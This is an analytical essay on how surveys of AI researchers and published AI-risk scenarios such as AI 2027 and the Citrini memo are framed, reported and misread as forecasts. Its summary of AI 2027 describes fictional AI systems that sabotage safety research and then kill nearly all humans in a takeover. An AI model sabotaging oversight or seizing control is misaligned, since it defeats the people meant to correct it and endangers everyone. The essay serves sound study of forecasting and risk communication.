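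The threshold for a catastrophe also matters, because it can cover harms of very different sizes. The examples included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure in the range that American regulators use, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. An expert who expects an expensive software failure and one who expects an engineered pandemic could therefore give the same answer.

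Some researchers ask only whether a scenario is plausible. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AI systems that improve themselves. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% found it not at all plausible. This is a reasonable way to check if a worst-case scenario deserves attention, but an expert could call a scenario plausible whether they thought its probability was 1% or 60%.

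### What worries researchers most

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted most of the nearly 4,000 answers, reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. She calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

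The answers correct the impression that most AI researchers spend their time worrying about extinction, but they don't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks misinformation is already certain may well name misinformation. So the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey and the 3% who named extinction in this one can both be right.

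Whether respondents volunteer an answer or react to a list also matters. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts gave its respondents a list of scenarios for the next 30 years, 46% thought that a powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% thought the same of the spread of false information. Respondents could be very concerned about everything on that list, whereas Karanam's colleagues had asked for the single greatest worry.

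Karanam's 3% for existential risk also depends on how she divided the answers into categories. She counted "alignment and control" separately at 4%, and "disempowerment" at 1%. The three total at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. Merging misuse with malicious use would create a much larger top category. Karanam acknowledges that sorting the answers by hand required subjective judgment.

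### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys don't respond. For its 2026 canvassing, the Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 experts, including 2,000 it had added to its list a few months earlier. It received 386 responses, and 249 people wrote at least a sentence or two. That is roughly 6% of the number invited, though some of the writers may not have been on the original list, because invitees could pass on the link.

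People with strong opinions seem more likely to take the time to write an unpaid essay, although the published figures don't compare writers with non-writers. Some essays may also be less independent than they look. Of the 197 writers who answered a question about language models, 26% said they had used one for at least part of their response.

AI Impacts uses a more systematic list, but few people respond to its surveys either. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and a reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open a survey about it.

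In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 68%. In either case, at least a third of AI researchers would hold that view, but we couldn't tell whether a majority did.

The results also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably contained too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it takes names. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, instead interviewed 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý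 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade concedes that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, and that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say.

### From "could" to "experts predict"

A worst-case scenario can be presented as a forecast without any fabrication. The title of Pew's 2023 report begins "As AI Spreads, Experts Predict", and a reader who sees only the title will take all of the harms in the report as predictions. The editors could defend "predict" because the question asked for likely changes, but some experts, including Schiff, wrote about what could happen.

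Survey results also change as people repeat them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 AI Impacts survey said in various ways that researchers think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. These headlines left out disempowerment, which the same question covered and some respondents may have thought much more likely than extinction. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% the "mean prediction", but it was the median. The mean was more than three times as high, so this mistake made the experts look less worried than they were.

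In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, says the median view is roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on developing it. He also leaves out disempowerment, and he adds the condition that development continues, which AI Impacts had not asked its respondents to assume. If a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, thinks there is an 80% chance that people will keep building, and thinks catastrophe is possible only if they do, her answer to Scher's version would be 10/80, or 12.5%. His figure is too high for extinction alone if many respondents were thinking of disempowerment, and too low if many expect people to stop building.

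Editors also choose which result to put first. Playtech headlined its article on the Cybernews poll with a warning about AI's greatest risk and the finding that almost 40% of researchers want to slow development. The article also reports that 48.5% expect AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 29% expect a bad one.

AI systems may repeat survey results in their own answers. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and found a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 ranged far more widely. In 18% of the models' explanations, they mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, and that the way companies trained them also shaped their answers. If several chatbots give the same 10% figure that a reader has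 already seen attributed to experts, all of those answers may come from the same source.

### Questions that would separate a worst case from a forecast

A survey could collect worst-case scenarios and forecasts from the same people, provided it asked for them separately. For the expert on hospitals, the questions might be these:

1. **The worst case.** What is the most harmful outcome for patients by 2035 that you consider plausible? Describe how it would happen.
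2. **Its probability.** How likely is it that, before the end of 2035, a national regulator will find that one faulty AI system seriously harmed at least 1,000 patients?
3. **The likeliest outcome.** What do you most expect to happen to patients instead? Describe it in as much detail as the worst case.
4. **The effect of precautions.** How likely is the harm if hospitals have to test such systems independently, and how likely if they don't? How likely is it that they will have to?
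5. **The reason.** Did you describe the worst case because you expect it, because it would be too costly to ignore, because you think others overlook it, or for some other reason?

An expert might give a 2% chance of the harm if independent testing becomes compulsory, an 8% chance if it doesn't, and a 50% chance that it will. Her overall probability of the harm should then be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8%, or 5%. If she gave 20% when asked for the overall probability, the researchers could point out the mismatch and ask her to reconsider.

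Answers to the last question would show how many experts write dark scenarios on purpose and why, which the canvassings do not show. Experts may not know their own motives perfectly, but their answers would be better evidence than a reader's guess.

The order of the questions could affect the answers, because describing a disaster may make it seem more likely. Researchers could ask a random half of the experts to estimate the probability before describing the disaster, and the other half to estimate it afterwards. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much writing the scenario changed the forecast.

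Experts should also be able to decline to give a number. In late 2026, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. Forcing that group to answer would produce numbers they don't believe, but leaving them out without saying so would make the experts look more certain than they are. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the share who declined next to the median.

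## How published AI scenarios are written and read

Unlike an expert answering someone else's survey question, the writer of a published scenario can choose what to describe and explain why on the first page. But readers and editors may still pass the story on as a prediction.

In February 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a story called *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. In the introduction he compares himself to a mechanic making last-minute checks on Apollo 13, who would talk about what could go wrong rather than how beautiful the stars will look. Clymer leaves out the good outcomes because he thinks finding faults is part of his job. He would have the same reason to write the story whether he put the chance of a takeover at 1% or 50%, so readers can't infer his estimate from the fact that he wrote it.

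### A best guess that many people read as a worst case

AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* two months later. Its writers call it their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy, but it is easy to mistake for the same kind of story because it has an ending in which nearly everybody dies.

In the story, an American company's AI systems learn to do nearly all its programming in early 2027. They speed up the company's research so much that by December AI is far better than the best humans at every mental task. China has stolen one of the company's models and is only months behind. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings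 in outside experts and switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in charge.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, spent over a year writing the scenario *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, describes the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Near the end, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the story's success.

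When the team began writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human work. By publication, his median was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, an earlier milestone, was 2030. Moving the plot by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team left it in 2027, which they still considered one of the most likely years. As in the earlier software project example, the most likely date can come well before the median when long delays are possible.

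Lifland also explains why the team didn't just choose the likeliest event at every step. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likeliest option will write 36 ordinary months in a row, but the chance of at least one extraordinary month in three years is

1 − 0.97^36 = 67%.

The team therefore added some surprises, and Lifland thinks they should probably have added more. They tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as whether the AI's goals would differ from people's, and filled in details that they considered improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AI's exact goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The story looks like a worst case mainly because the AI kills everyone. Lifland puts the chance of that at less than 50% even if the AI has the wrong goals, and says many of his co-writers were close to 50% at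 the time.

*AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Its writers considered the race more likely, but added the slowdown partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. They also wanted to see what success would require. They tried to write a version in which people had enough time to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic, so the slowdown ending relies on a good deal of luck. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, objects that this ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and says people should understand it as an exercise in hope.

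The story reached far more people than the team expected. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its readers included the US vice-president, JD Vance. Many readers focused on the year in the title, although the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the team added a note to the first page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland recalls that journalists also attributed his forecasts to the better-known Kokotajlo, even though a label beside the graphs identified them as his.

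Some summaries of AI 2027 are gloomier than the scenario itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox write that it ended in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". In the slowdown ending, a small committee does control the AIs, but AI 2027 says the committee could plausibly either keep its power or give it up.

### Grading the story

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions, so its writers could check them against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, a year of real progress covers about eight months of the story.

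| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best model solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months, by the team's estimate |

The programming score started at 72%, and the best model gained only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. But revenue grew slightly faster than in the story.

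The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The team averaged the predictions within each subject before combining the subjects, and got between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team chose the method that gave lower figures, which is some reason to trust their grading.

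They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but vague wording made some easy to meet. One commenter pointed out that they had predicted developers would update their models "frequently" without saying how often.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's. It had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the test scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't show that progress sped up. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would take over programming in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. The team also recorded some clear misses. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI research in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The team's largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they now doubt that the survey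 they chose measures this well.

These grades are weak evidence about either ending, because the predictions for 2025 and 2026 came mostly from extending existing trends. The writers warned from the start that they were much less certain about what followed. In August they specified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments slow AI down and the predicted advances arrive late, the delay will no longer count against the forecasts.

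### Five futures without a favourite

Other writers publish several futures and don't say which they expect. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each, so that officials can test a policy against all of them. In a 2025 exercise with the Canadian government, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, also avoided saying which future it expected.

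CFG lists the assumptions behind each scenario. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt the technology slowly and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has largely stalled. The scenario runs until 2029, but readers can already check some of it. In its August update, the AI Futures Project put growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, at 15 points a year. The plateau hasn't come on CFG's schedule, though it could still come later.

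A set of scenarios can contain a forecast even if it doesn't say which scenario is most likely. One of CFG's main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a claim about probability. CFG therefore includes no future in which life goes on much as before, so an official who uses the set can't test whether her policy would waste money in that case.

Two sets of scenarios may also share a source. CFG sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the AI 2027 team, while preparing its own scenarios. An event that appears in both CFG's scenarios and AI 2027 therefore doesn't count as two independent opinions.

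### A scenario that reached the stock market

On February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with the investor Alap Shah as if it were a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. Fortune (2026) reports that US unemployment in the memo is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%.

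OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the opening of the piece, which Citrini clearly labels "a scenario, not a prediction." Citrini says its sole intent is to model a possibility that others have neglected. The next day, the news site Invezz ran the headline *S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028* (2026). The article did call the piece a scenario, but anyone who saw only the headline would have taken it for a forecast.

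The Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points that Monday, and only 27% of stocks rose. The market columnist DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason for the fall, but added that it had frightened a market that was already nervous. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first dip "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) questioned whether the fall was really about AI.

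The best evidence that the memo had an effect is that every stock it named fell by several percent, as Oninvest reports, but most other stocks fell that day too. If ten randomly chosen stocks each had a 73% chance of not rising, and their prices moved independently, the chance that none would rise would be 0.73^10, or 4%. The real chance was much higher, because share prices move together and Citrini had picked companies that investors already thought AI might harm. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that Citrini didn't mention.

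Even if the memo did move share prices, investors may not have mistaken it for a forecast. Suppose it persuaded them to raise their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from 2% to 5%. Share prices should then fall by about 0.03 × 38%, or 1.1%, which would be a sensible response if investors had overlooked the risk before.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. The comparison may also fit in another way, because historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic.

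Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that used current economic data. Such data can show whether the first steps of the scenario have begun, but can't rule out the rest happening by 2028.

### Do dark scenarios advertise the technology?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He complained that critics often accept a company's claims about what its product can do and just change the promised benefits into horrors. These critics still spread the message the company most wants the public to hear, that its product is immensely powerful.

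Citrini opens its memo by asking what would happen if the firm's optimism about AI "continues to be right" and this turned out to be bad for the economy. A reader who rejects that optimism has no reason to fear the crisis the memo describes. The AI 2027 team also assumed very fast progress and overestimated it, at least for 2025.

An assumption that suits a company's marketing can still be true. The team's prediction about revenue, for example, was slightly too low. Their advice doesn't resemble advertising either. Axios reports that they now propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies disclose more. But an official who reads in their story that China is a few months behind may decide to race, even though the team says the story isn't meant as a recommendation.

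Critics also worry that a story that makes disaster seem inevitable might persuade people to give up instead of trying to prevent it. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody acts and 5% if people do, a difference of five percentage points. After reading a frightening story, she changes these figures to 60% and 58%. She is far more afraid, but now thinks acting would reduce the risk by only two points. If the story had also shown her a realistic way out and she had settled on 60% and 30%, she would have a stronger reason to act than she had before reading it.

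The AI 2027 team can cite its second ending in reply. Lifland adds that people have started working on AI safety because of the story. That is probably true, but he is less likely to hear from readers who despaired and did nothing. A way out that comforts one reader may also strike another as false hope, as the critique on MIRI's site shows.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence against distraction, but it doesn't settle whether scenarios make people fatalistic, because a headline is much shorter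 than a scenario and being concerned is different from believing that one can help.

### Hopeful scenarios

Unlike Clymer, some writers deliberately leave out the disaster. Thilo Stadelmann, an AI researcher in Switzerland, wrote a hopeful scenario for 2035. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project followed its best-guess scenario with *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list.

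A hopeful scenario can show readers what they might work towards, which a warning often doesn't, but its writer can also hide the hardest step. A commenter on the announcement praised the detail but objected that the story depends on politicians adopting the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He thought the government might take over the AI companies instead, and he couldn't find that possibility in the story. The team considers its plan only "plausible enough to aim for" and, as with many worst cases, gives no probability for it.

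### How to label a scenario

A scenario's writer should state its purpose and probability. Clymer and Citrini both stated a purpose. Citrini's opening also mentions "left tail risks", traders' jargon for unlikely but large losses, but readers can't tell whether that means 1% or 20%. The AI 2027 team published forecasts, but then chose a title that drew attention to a single year. A probability is more useful if it is conditional on what people do. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help officials much in judging whether their decisions would change that chance.

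CFG gives the best example of naming assumptions, which readers can use to find out why two scenarios differ. The stated assumptions have to match the story, though. CFG's "Plateau" scenario assumes that AI's abilities hit a hard ceiling, but in one of its two endings a giant training run produces much more reliable agents.

Writers should also list early signs that would confirm or refute the story. The AI 2027 team named several for the end of 2026, including a leading company with annualized revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they said they would expect human-level AI much sooner if they saw clear evidence of an accelerating trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own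 or automates more than half of AI research.

With invented numbers, Citrini's label might have read:

> We wrote this to show how AI could cause a recession by replacing office workers. We think there is a 3% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% by June 2028. In the story, we assume that companies can replace these workers within two years and that few of the workers find similar jobs. If unemployment is still below 5% in June 2027, we will lower our estimate. A second memo describes what we think is most likely to happen.

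An editor could still write a misleading headline, but only by ignoring a number in the first few lines. Experiments on fear suggest that some readers would ignore the number too.

The writer promises an alternative scenario in the last sentence of that label, and producing it takes the most work. The AI 2027 team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for other people's scenarios, and Lifland says he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. A detailed scenario can take a year to write, and most people who disagree with one would rather write a short criticism. A writer who wants readers to consider another future may have to write it herself, in as much detail as the first, and say which of the two she expects.
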